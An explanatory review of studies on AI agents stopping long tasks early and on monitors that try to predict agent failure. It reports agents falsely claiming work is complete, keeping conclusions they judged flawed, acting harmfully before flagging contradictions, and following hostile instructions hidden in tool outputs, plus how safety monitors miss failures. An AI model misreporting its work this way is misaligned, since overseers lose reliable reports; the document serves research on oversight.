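Stopping before the limit can be a good decision. Compaction may lose details that the agent needs, and a partial result is usually more useful than a run that breaks off mid-edit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has seen Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 stop early on large tasks, accepts that it may be rational to stop before compaction, but he argues that the model should then give that reason instead of claiming that the work is done.

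A model may stop because it expects to lose context but say only "the task is complete", and an overseer who reads only that message can't learn about the expectation. A model may also claim to lack room when it stops for another reason. The detector that Igbinedion and colleagues used would miss the first case and count the second as context anxiety.

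## Why AI agents stop before the work is done

An agent with hours to work often ends its run long before its time is up. Some agents may hurry because they wrongly expect to be cut off. Others may stop because they no longer expect to succeed. In that case, a self-stop, which is an agent's decision to end a run with time or budget left, would be a forecast of task failure.

But an agent may also stop because it thinks the task is finished. If agents stop because they expect to fail, they should stop after long periods without progress and mostly at low scores. If they stop because they correctly judge the task finished, their scores should be close to the best achievable.

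### Two thousand recorded runs

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) examined runs from two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as making a program faster, with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models attempted each task three times, and 665 of these runs had usable records. FrontierSWE has 34 software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit. Its public records cover 1,517 runs by nine models, including 724 with a complete history of grades.

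On AutoLab and FrontierSWE, an agent can submit work repeatedly, and only its best graded submission counts. Working longer can therefore raise a run's score but never lower it. Even so, agents ended 65.6% of the AutoLab runs themselves, after using a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the limit, at a median of 53% of the limit. FrontierSWE doesn't record why runs ended, but 98.5% of the early endings came soon after a submission, so the agent probably chose to stop in most of them.

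The table shows the AutoLab results by model. The last two columns rank the models by how much their scores rose after the first 5% of the budget, one per unit of budget and the other per unit of time spent working.

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median budget used | Rank by gain per budget | Rank by gain per working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 6 | 1 |
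| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 5 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 2 | 6 |

The two models that stopped earliest, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, also improved fastest while they worked. This is partly because scores rise fastest early in a run, and these models worked only then. But when Zheng and colleagues compared all seven models over the same early period, Gemini 3.1 Pro still improved fastest and GPT-5.5 ranked third, so slow progress does not explain why they stopped so early.

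### What happens just before a stop

Zheng and colleagues compared runs by the same model, on the same task, at the same point in the budget, so that the runs differed only in how they had gone so far. Comparing all stopped runs with all continuing ones would have mixed hard tasks with easy ones and strong models with weak ones.

The longer a run had gone without improving, the less likely it was to stop compared with its siblings. Each doubling of the time since its last improvement multiplied its odds of stopping by about 0.59 on AutoLab and 0.65 on FrontierSWE. If agents stopped because they expected to fail, stalled runs should have been more likely to stop.

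Recent submissions explain the apparent link between recent improvement and stopping. When the analysis included the time since the last graded submission, recent improvement no longer predicted stopping, but a recent submission did. The current score did not predict stopping either. An extra 10 points changed the chance of stopping in the next step by 0.00 percentage points on AutoLab and −0.06 on FrontierSWE. Final submissions were also less likely to set a new best score for the run than the same runs' other submissions. On AutoLab, 26% of final submissions did so, compared with 47% of the others, and on FrontierSWE the figures were 30% and 44%.

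In some further tests, the score had a small effect on stopping. On FrontierSWE, a submission that took a run past the median final score of other models raised the run's chance of stopping in the next step by 7.2 percentage points. AutoLab showed no clear effect like this, but its agents were slightly more likely to stop right after a submission if their score was already high. Both increases suggest that agents stop because they think the work is good enough, not because they expect to fail.

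An agent may decide to stop first and then hand in what it has, so the timing doesn't prove that handing in work causes it to stop. About a fifth of the versions that AutoLab agents saved had descriptions that suggested wrapping up, and agents stopped within one step after 31.2% of these, compared with 4.6% of the others.

The agents' final messages on AutoLab give some evidence of why they stopped. In 86.7% of self-stops, the agent claimed that the work was complete. The agent mentioned time in only 3.4%, and agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of all runs, so the expectation of a time limit can explain few of these stops.

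In about a quarter of the messages (26.4%), the agent claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. These claims come closest to a forecast that more work would bring no gain, and they were partly informative. Sibling runs later overtook 24% of the runs with such a claim, compared with 46% of the runs with other claims of completion.

In about 11% of the self-stops, the agent ended a message without deciding to stop work, and the software treated this as the end of the task. The agent had announced its next step and then ended its turn, written a command as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. A sibling run later overtook 66% of these runs.

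To estimate how many points agents lost by stopping early, Zheng and colleagues looked at sibling runs that were still working and scored within five points of the stopped run. By the deadline, these siblings had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. With stricter matching on AutoLab, the gains were 4.7 to 8.4 points. The stopped runs might have gained less if they had continued, since agents may keep going because they have a promising idea left to try.

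A more direct test is to prevent agents from stopping. The software for the EdgeBench benchmark does this, and 31% to 43% of the progress each model made between hours 2 and 12 came after hour 6. In another project, Infrathon, researchers told agents that had declared their work complete to keep going, and scores rose by 7% to 25%. That test covered only three selected runs, so gains of this size may not be typical.

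### When more work is worthwhile

Zheng and colleagues also compared two quantities that a good stopping decision might depend on: how long a run has gone without improving, and its headroom, which is the gap between its best score and a level that seems achievable on the task.

On FrontierSWE, the longer an agent had gone without improving its best score, the less likely it was to do so in the next step. Each doubling of that time multiplied the odds by 0.74. The effect on AutoLab was weaker, at 0.92, and could be due to chance. Longer stalls did not predict smaller improvements.

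Headroom predicts the size of the next improvement. When a run was 10 points behind its siblings, its next jump was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE, where the average jumps were 14.2 and 9.9 points. In one example, two GLM-5.2 runs on the same task had both gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run at 65 points later gained 22.7 points, and the run at 91 gained 1.0.

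The researchers built these findings into a model of optimal stopping, which works as follows:

1. At each step, a run has some chance of a new best score. This chance never rises as the run gets older or its stall gets longer, except that a new best ends the stall.
2. If a new best comes, its average size depends on the headroom. More headroom never means a smaller average improvement.
3. Another step costs a fixed amount, which represents the price of time.
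4. The expected net gain from one more step is therefore

chance of a new best × average improvement − cost of the step.

If this is positive, the agent should continue. If it would be zero or negative even for a run that had just improved, the agent should stop, because neither the headroom nor the chance of a new best can rise above its present level for such a run.

Suppose the chance of a new best is 20% just after an improvement and 10% after a long stall, the average improvement is half the headroom, and each step deducts 0.5 points.

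| Headroom | Net gain if the run just improved | Net gain after a long stall | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | −0.1 | −0.3 | Stop |
| 7 points | +0.2 | −0.15 | Continue if it just improved; unclear if stalled |
| 20 points | +1.5 | +0.5 | Continue |

The stall affects the decision only when the headroom is between 5 and 10 points. Even in that range, a stalled run should not always stop. The next step alone is not worth taking, but a new best would make further improvements more likely. The theorem does not settle this case. In the recorded runs, the estimated value of the next step led to the same decision with or without the stall at 80% of working steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE.

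Stopping every stalled run, or stopping after each submission, will therefore end some runs that could still gain 20 points. Zheng and colleagues tested several stopping rules by replaying the recorded runs. A rule based mainly on headroom scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab and 5.4 higher on FrontierSWE than the best simpler strategies that used the same amount of working time. Replacing headroom with the length of the stall cut that advantage by more than half. Starting a new run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE over a single run with the same time limit.

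However, an agent working alone doesn't know its headroom, which the researchers estimated from other models' final scores on the same task. An agent at 65 points that believes 66 is the limit has good reason to stop, even if other models reach 90. The study therefore gives strong evidence that self-stops are not accurate forecasts of how much an agent could still gain. It can't rule out that they reflect inaccurate forecasts, because the researchers didn't measure what the agents believed was achievable.

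### False finishes

An agent may mistakenly treat a task as finished because it cannot detect what is missing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long computer tasks, with a 90-minute limit for each. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress, and 0.95 counts as success. Most of the score comes from hidden tests that are harder than the examples the agent can check.

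Agents ended 124 unsuccessful runs themselves. Fourteen of these runs scored at least 0.75, and Li and colleagues call them false finishes. Seven models stopped on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left, which suggests that the work looked complete to them. Other stops came much earlier, and Kimi K2.6's stops had an average score of only 0.11. The paper attributes early exits to overconfidence, but a low score is equally consistent with an agent giving up.

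Of the 660 unsuccessful runs on this benchmark that Li and colleagues classified, 79% ran out of time while the agent was still working, and agents ended only 19% themselves. Agents therefore don't generally end their own runs as often as they do on AutoLab, and the rate probably depends on how tight the time limit is.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) found many more early finishes among agents that help patients obtain care. In one case, the agent must find out which insurer will pay for a walker, get a prescription and place the order. Fourteen models attempted each of 47 simulated cases three times. The models could see how many of their 150 actions remained, but not the list of required outcomes.

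Agents failed to reach all the required outcomes in 1,053 of the 1,974 runs. In 744 of these (71%), the agent declared the case finished while required work was still open. Only 219 reached the action limit. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had already taken at least one action that could have changed the case.

Reviewers who did not know the model or the result then read the agents' final reports. Of the 717 reports that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) did so falsely. Such claims were correct 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 but only 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are approximate because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately.

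By the same figures, a false belief in success can explain only some of the early finishes. Even if all 233 false claims came from the 744 early finishes, about two thirds of those finishes would still have had no clear claim of completion. Across all runs, another 34% of reports described a mix of finished and unfinished work, so some agents probably stopped even though their own reports listed unfinished work.

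Another experiment suggests why others might have believed they had finished. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a list of steps known to work. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The models could carry out the steps but often failed to discover them, so they could have stopped without knowing that any were missing.

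How often failing agents claim success depends heavily on the setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analyzed 9,876 runs of a customer-service benchmark. Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures when only the agent could change the system's records, but in only 3% when the user could also make changes. On another benchmark, coding agents that explicitly reported their status claimed success in 75.8% of failures.

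### Continuing with impossible tasks

Agents do not reliably quit when they have reason to expect failure. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks but withheld a capability they needed, and the agents frequently continued anyway. Runs that continued until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early, depending on the model.

An agent that always quits would do well on a test made up only of impossible tasks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse it or ask a question about it. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and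 random choices would earn at most 25%.

The 17 models scored between 33.0% (GPT-4o) and 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). On average, they correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1% of those they should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks it should decline. A model that correctly completed the first task in a pair was no more likely to decline the second, so judging when to stop appears to be a separate skill from doing the work.

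Average paired accuracy was 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool and 28% when it had conflicting evidence. A missing tool is the clearest sign that a task cannot succeed, so this result is some evidence that agents stop when they can foresee failure. But agents often ignored warnings that appeared only during the run. In 74% of the failures to stop on such tasks, the agent had already received the warning in a tool's output.

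In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for booking a new one contradicted each other. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) notes that agents may judge a task infeasible without acting on that judgment. An agent that keeps working may therefore already have recognized that it will fail.

### Permission to quit

An agent's instructions can also determine whether it stops. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, such as bank transfers, in which the instructions were ambiguous and mistakes could be harmful. One version of the prompt did not mention quitting, a second permitted the agent to quit at any time, and a third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

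Averaged over the 12 models, agents quit 10% of tasks when they had permission to quit and 25% when they had the firmer instruction. Rates varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 34% to 72% and GPT-5's from 0.7% to 12%, while a small Llama model never quit under the firmer instruction.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send all of their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With permission to quit, the agent recognized the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway. With the firmer instruction, it stopped and asked which address to use. The instruction changed how the agent acted on the same evidence. Bonagiri and colleagues call the tendency to carry on a "compulsion to act".

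The firmer instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that the agents mostly quit tasks that they would have failed or handled badly. This is possible, but most models started with helpfulness scores of only about 1, which left little room to fall. The instruction also told agents to quit because of risk, not because of likely failure. For example, an agent can have good reason not to make a transfer even when it is certain that the transfer will go through.

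### Mistaken belief in success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured models' expectations of success directly. They ran three models on 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked separate copies of each model to estimate the chance of success from either a run in progress or the finished change to the code.

| Model | Average estimate three quarters of the way through | Average estimate for the finished work | Actual success rate |
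|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 61% | 27% |

All three models greatly overestimated the chance that finished work was correct. Opus 4.5's estimate was also much higher for finished work than for a run in progress. This could help explain why agents stop after handing something in, since finished work may look convincing even when it is wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the copies that judged the finished work did not see the run that produced it.

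The estimates made during the runs are also evidence against reading a stop as a forecast of failure. Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at only 17% three quarters of the way through, yet the runs had continued to that point. These estimates were not a good guide to the outcome either. Kaddour and colleagues found that the averages for successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points of each other.

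Agents may also finish despite recognizing that their work is flawed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) examined 800 runs in which agents did scientific research and then reviewed their own reports. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a critical problem in its review but left the conclusion unchanged.

One agent reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4% at forecasting a building's energy use. In its own review, the agent wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and the result therefore "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple comparison, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract. Fei and colleagues used another AI agent to label the runs, and they consider labels of this kind less reliable than the others. Even so, the example shows that an agent's confident final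 claim can contradict its own assessment.

Most of the AutoLab stops look more like agents wrongly believing they had succeeded than agents expecting to fail. The agents usually stopped soon after handing in work, without a long stall, and said the task was complete. But a learned routine would produce the same pattern. Fine-tuning teaches chat models to end their turn where a good reply would finish, and an agent may carry this habit into long tasks by producing something, reporting on it and stopping. Its report would then claim completion because such reports usually do, whether or not the agent had estimated its chance of success.

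Stronger models have since replaced most of those in these studies, so the rates of early stopping may be out of date. But the pattern appears in more than one generation of models. FrontierSWE includes newer models than AutoLab, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, and its runs also tended to end soon after a submission. The share of runs that ended early ranged from 38% to 100% across its models.

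An experiment could test whether agents stop because they mistakenly believe that more work will not raise their score, or because they routinely stop after submitting. Researchers would save each run when the agent submits and make three copies of the agent. They would ask the first how likely another hour of work is to raise the score, tell the second that other models have scored 25 points higher on the task, and leave the third alone. If the belief explains the stopping, agents should stop mainly when their own estimate is low, and many should continue when told about the higher scores. If they follow a routine, they would stop regardless of their estimate or what they were told.

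## Whether stopping signals can warn of failure

An overseer cannot treat an agent's decision to stop as a warning, because most agents that stop early claim to have finished. A warning has to come from something the overseer can measure while the run continues, such as token probabilities, hidden states or the text so far. A score based on any of these is a useful warning only if it:

1. separates runs that will fail from runs that will succeed;
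2. does so early enough for someone to act;
3. adds to what the visible text already shows;
4. still works on new tasks and new models.

Many studies report only how well a score meets the first requirement. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen failing run above a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### High AUC without a warning

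De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that a score can have a nearly perfect AUC without giving any early warning. They studied responses in which a model starts repeating itself and continues until it hits the length limit. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from each of three openly available models, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A few percent of the responses ended in such a loop, and they marked the token where each loop began.

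One monitor tracks only response length and raises an alarm when a response reaches the limit. Its AUC is above 0.998 for all three models, because every looping response reaches the limit and hardly any others do. But the alarm comes only at the last token, which for the Apertus model was typically 3,276 tokens after the loop had begun.

A linear probe on the hidden states also had an AUC above 0.99 for every model, but it often raised an alarm much earlier. The table shows how often the first alarm in a looping response came before the loop. Each monitor's threshold allowed false alarms on about 5% of healthy responses. The random monitor flags tokens at random, and the confidence monitor uses the probabilities the model gave its recent tokens.

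| Model | Probe | Random monitor | Confidence monitor | Probe's typical first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 13% | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% | 10% | 137 tokens before the loop |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 5% | 108 tokens after the loop began |

The confidence monitor did worse than chance at warning because a model becomes confident only once it is repeating itself. The probe gave real warnings for two of the models, but these transferred poorly to prompts from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training. On those prompts, the Llama and Mistral probes still detected almost every loop, but only 20% and 12% of their first alarms, respectively, came before the loop began.

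### False alarms

A monitor with a high AUC can still miss every failure if the overseer can tolerate only a few false alarms. Suppose 100 runs succeed and 10 fail, and six of the successful runs score higher than all the failing ones, while the other 94 score lower than all of them. The AUC is 0.94. But if the overseer can tolerate only five false alarms, the threshold has to be above the sixth-highest score among the successful runs, so the monitor catches no failures.

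Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found such a case when testing an agent that sometimes followed hostile instructions hidden in its tools' results. One probe predicted this behavior with an AUC of 0.92 across individual runs. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. With a limit of 10%, two other monitors raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases, so thresholds set on one group of tasks did not hold on the next.

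Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After 20 checks it is about 64%. An overseer who monitors long runs therefore has to set the limit on false alarms for the whole run instead of for each check.

### What hidden states can add to the text

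A model computes its hidden state from the text it has read and written, so the state cannot contain information about the outcome that is missing from that text. Gao states as a formal result that an ideal reader of the full text could always predict the outcome at least as well as any probe. In practice, though, a probe may extract the information better, or with less computation, than the readers available to an overseer.

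Adding hidden states to a text monitor improves detection on some tasks but not others. Gao compared monitors that read only the text with monitors that also used hidden states. In predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, adding hidden states raised the share of refusals detected from 61% to 72%, at thresholds set for 5% false alarms. In the test with hostile instructions, the text monitor detected two of the 38 cases and the combined monitor detected one.

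### Predictable failure and expected failure

A monitor that predicts an agent's failure shows that the failure was predictable, but not that the agent expected it. Similarly, a doctor may predict from a blood test that a patient will fall ill, even though the patient expects to stay healthy.

An overseer can read a stopping probability from the acting model's output without training anything, whereas a probe is a separate predictor that must be trained. It learns from labeled examples which patterns in the acting model's hidden states precede failure, and one of those patterns may only reflect that the task is hard. As with the probes for remaining length, an accurate prediction does not show that the model itself uses the pattern.

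A predictor can be further removed from the acting model. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a forecaster to read one completed run from a reasoning model and predict how consistent that model would be if it ran again on the same input. The training labels required dozens to hundreds of new runs per input. The forecaster could be accurate even if the reasoning model had no estimate of its own consistency.

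### Stop-token probability as a monitor

Using the stopping probability as a warning signal would take little extra computation, since the model already calculates it at every step, but nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether it predicts failure. None of the simple monitors that De Negri and colleagues compared with their probes uses the stop token's probability. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), a study of confident errors, skips end-of-text tokens when measuring certainty, because the aim is to measure the probability of the answer itself.

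In the closest test, *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) tried to save energy on laptops by stopping agents that were likely to fail. After each step, their monitor records the ten lowest probabilities among the tokens the agent wrote, the number of tokens, and the overlap with the previous step. A small classifier, trained on finished runs, uses these to predict whether the agent will fail.

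For Qwen models with 30 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.6 and 0.7 in the early steps, both for answering questions with web searches and for fixing software. This was enough to cut the energy wasted on failed runs by about 15% to 20% while losing fewer than 5% of the successes. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the predictions were no better than guessing.

These results give only indirect evidence about stop tokens. The predictions were based partly on length and repetition, and the monitor recorded the probabilities of the tokens the agent chose, not the probability of stopping at points where it continued.

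The probability of a whole output has similar limits. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that, for one model on one dataset, answers the model gives a higher probability are often more likely to be correct. But when comparing several answers to the same question, or different ways of generating answers, a higher probability does not reliably mean a better answer. The link between probability and correctness may therefore exist partly because easy questions get probable answers.

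Confidence also does not reveal errors that the model makes confidently. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a monitor that compares each token's probability with the model's uncertainty. Such a monitor cannot respond to a token the model is confident about, whether that token is right or wrong. On artificial token sequences, it raised an alarm on 63% of healthy sequences but only 42% of those imitating a confident loop.

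A stop-token monitor would also have difficulty because some failures fit a high stopping probability and others a low one. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways agents fail, including stopping before the task is complete, continuing after it is complete, and repeating earlier steps. A high stopping probability would fit the first of these and a low one would fit the other two, so no single threshold would catch all three. Wrong answers to the multiplication problems ended with the same token as right ones, and many other failures, such as misreading an instruction or calling a tool incorrectly, need not affect the stopping probability at all.

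The stopping probability also gives little advance notice, because it covers only the next token. It transfers poorly between models, which differ in which stop token they usually produce and in the best threshold for methods such as ThinkBrake. On present evidence, an overseer has no good reason to use it as a general failure monitor.

The stopping probability might still help warn of loops, because a model in a loop keeps choosing other tokens over the stop token. Researchers could test this by adding the stopping probability at the end of each sentence to De Negri and colleagues' comparison. It would be a useful warning if drops in it preceded loops more often than random alarms did, including on prompts from new sources.

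Training a model on any of these signals, or giving it hostile input, can make the signal uninformative.

### Predicting behavior before the first token

Probes can predict some properties of a model's reply before the model writes anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe predicted one property, such as which answer the model would choose after reasoning or whether it would decline to answer.

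The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Using examples kept out of training, Ashok and May set this threshold at the lowest confidence for which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were right. When confidence is below the threshold, the model writes its reply as usual.

On 27 text classification datasets, the researchers used the probe's prediction in place of the model's reasoning when the probe was confident. This cut computation by an average of 65%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. The probes also transferred to new datasets. Trained only on other datasets for the same kind of task, they cut computation by an average of 81% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

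The probes predicted some behaviors better than others. For 83% of a set of malicious and harmless requests, the probe made confident predictions about whether the model would refuse. On two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, it made confident predictions in 44% and 15% of cases. More than 90% of its confident predictions were right on each of the three sets. It was harder to predict whether the model would break a required data format. On two of three datasets, the probe made confident predictions in at least 8% of cases, and at least 84% of them were right, but on the third it made no predictions.

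Ashok and May's probes were close to guessing when predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can use only information the model already contains. A model that has learned a false fact may have a hidden state much like that of a model that has learned a true one. The probes could therefore predict what the model would do much better than whether it would be right. They also did worse on prompts that led to longer outputs, which suggests they may be less reliable for monitoring long tasks.

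Probes that read the output as well as the prompt can predict correctness better, but they may be recognizing a correct answer already in the text rather than forecasting one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict correctness from the text before the final answer line. In an audit of 1,557 answers, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning before that line.

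The same audit found that a length limit had distorted the labels for another set of problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers were marked correct, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the software could read were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong had been cut off, so a probe trained on those labels would partly have learned to predict which answers were too long for the limit.

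### Ending agent runs that will fail

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to predict whether an agent's whole run would fail. They tested three small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent must make an item by following multi-step recipes, and in WebShop it must find and buy a product that matches a request. They ran each model 800 times in each environment.

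After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe predicts failure from the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. In TextCraft, the probe's AUC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 by the third, while the AUC for Llama was near chance for the first two rounds.

A simpler monitor used the average probability of the agent's tokens, the amount of text and the number of error messages. It was barely better than chance in the first round and became informative only around the third or fourth. By then, more than a third of the runs had finished. Adding the monitor's features to the probe did not improve the probe.

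Ruan and colleagues then turned the predictions into a rule for ending runs. After each round, the rule compares a run's score with that round's threshold and stops the run if the score reaches it. If two checks each keep 98% of the successful runs, together they keep between 96% and 98%, depending on how many of the same successful runs both would stop. The researchers therefore searched 46,656 combinations of settings for the one that saved the most tokens while keeping a chosen share of all successful runs. The table shows the savings for targets of 90% and 95%.

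| Environment | Model | Tokens saved, keeping 90% | Tokens saved, keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 17% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47% | 27% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 36% | 21% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 14% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 42% |

These are the best results here for predicting failure early, but they don't settle whether the other two requirements are met. The comparison monitor was designed to use little compute, so the study does not show that hidden states predict failure better than a capable language model that reads the whole record. The researchers also trained and calibrated a new probe for each combination of model and environment. They never split a task's runs between training and test data, so they tested each probe on new tasks, but they did not test a probe in a new environment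 without retraining it.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. Some TextCraft items need many more steps than others, so a probe could do well after one round by detecting that the recipe is hard. Each TextCraft task had eight runs, so researchers could test this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. If the probe still separated them, it would have to be detecting something about the run itself.

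### A small model that reads the agent's steps

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a separate monitor that reads the agent's recent actions and their results. It needs no access to hidden states, so it can monitor models that a company offers only through a paid service. The main version combines five separately trained copies of a language model with seven billion parameters.

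The training data come from finished programming runs, which tests had marked as successes or failures. Each example contains the number of steps so far and the last three actions with their results. Every example from a failed run gets the label "abort", even if the agent had done nothing wrong by then. Examples from successful runs get the label "continue", except those from the last two steps, which get "deliver". The monitor learns to predict the label, and its failure score is the probability it gives to "abort".

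In use, the monitor checks a run after 5 steps and then after every third step. To set the threshold, the researchers recorded the highest score that each of 90 successful runs reached at any check. They put the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these scores, so it would have stopped at most four of the runs, or about 4%. Using each run's highest score accounts for the repeated checks, because a single score above the threshold ends the run.

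The main test used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The researchers compared runs at similar levels of spending so that long, expensive runs would not dominate. The monitor's AUC was 0.622, compared with 0.491 for the same model before training and 0.489 for a rule that only counted steps.

At the chosen threshold, the monitor let 99.0% of the successful runs finish and stopped 5.0% of the failing ones. Of the 425 runs in this test, 306 would have succeeded and 119 would have failed. The monitor stopped about 3 successful runs and 6 failing ones, and the other 113 failing runs continued to the end. Two thirds of the runs it stopped would have failed, compared with 28% of all runs. The cost per solved problem fell by 4.5%.

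The same method gave very different results with another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used one threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna on both benchmarks and set another for Claude.

| Agent | Benchmark | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Verified | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Pro | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | 43% |
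| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | No alarms |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pro | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | 70% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, the AUC was 0.614, almost the same as in the main test, but the monitor stopped 28% of the successful runs. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because longer runs get more checks. The cost per solved problem still fell by 24%, because the monitor also avoided a lot of spending. A user who wants cheap solutions might accept this, but one who needs a particular problem solved probably would not.

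Two examples from the main benchmark suggest that the monitor responds to visible difficulty. It wrongly stopped an agent that was struggling to recover a stuck terminal but would have succeeded. It missed an agent that reported passing its own tests and being ready to finish, but then failed the official tests. The monitor may therefore miss agents that mistakenly report that they have finished, and these agents account for many early stops.

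The text also contains more information than this small monitor can use. When Claude Opus 5 read the same excerpts from Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on SWE-bench Verified, its AUC was 0.747. It caught 32 of the 99 failures and stopped 14 of the 326 successes. But its checks were so expensive that the cost per solved problem rose by 35%.

### Rare events

A monitor that is useful for common failures can be nearly useless for rare ones. Suppose an overseer wants to catch a serious event that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and the monitor has the same rates as StopLoss in its main test. It catches 5% of the events and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other runs. In a million runs:

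- 1,000 runs contain the event, and the monitor catches 50 of them;
- 999,000 runs do not, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 9,990 of them.

Only 50 of the 10,040 alarms are right, or about 0.5%, and the monitor misses 950 events. In general, if *p* is the share of runs with the event, *d* is the share of those runs that the monitor catches, and *f* is the false alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = *pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

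Most of the change comes from *p*, which was 28% in the coding test and is 0.1% here. Even a monitor that caught every event, with the same false alarm rate, would be right in only 9% of its alarms.

An alarm still raises the probability of the event from 0.1% to about 0.5%. That might justify a quick automatic check, but probably not shutting down every run that triggers an alarm. If the monitor still caught 5% of events, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000 for half its alarms to be correct.

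It would be hard to verify a rate that low. Gao gives the minimum number of independent, uneventful runs needed to establish with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms below a rate *f*:

number of runs ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − *f*).

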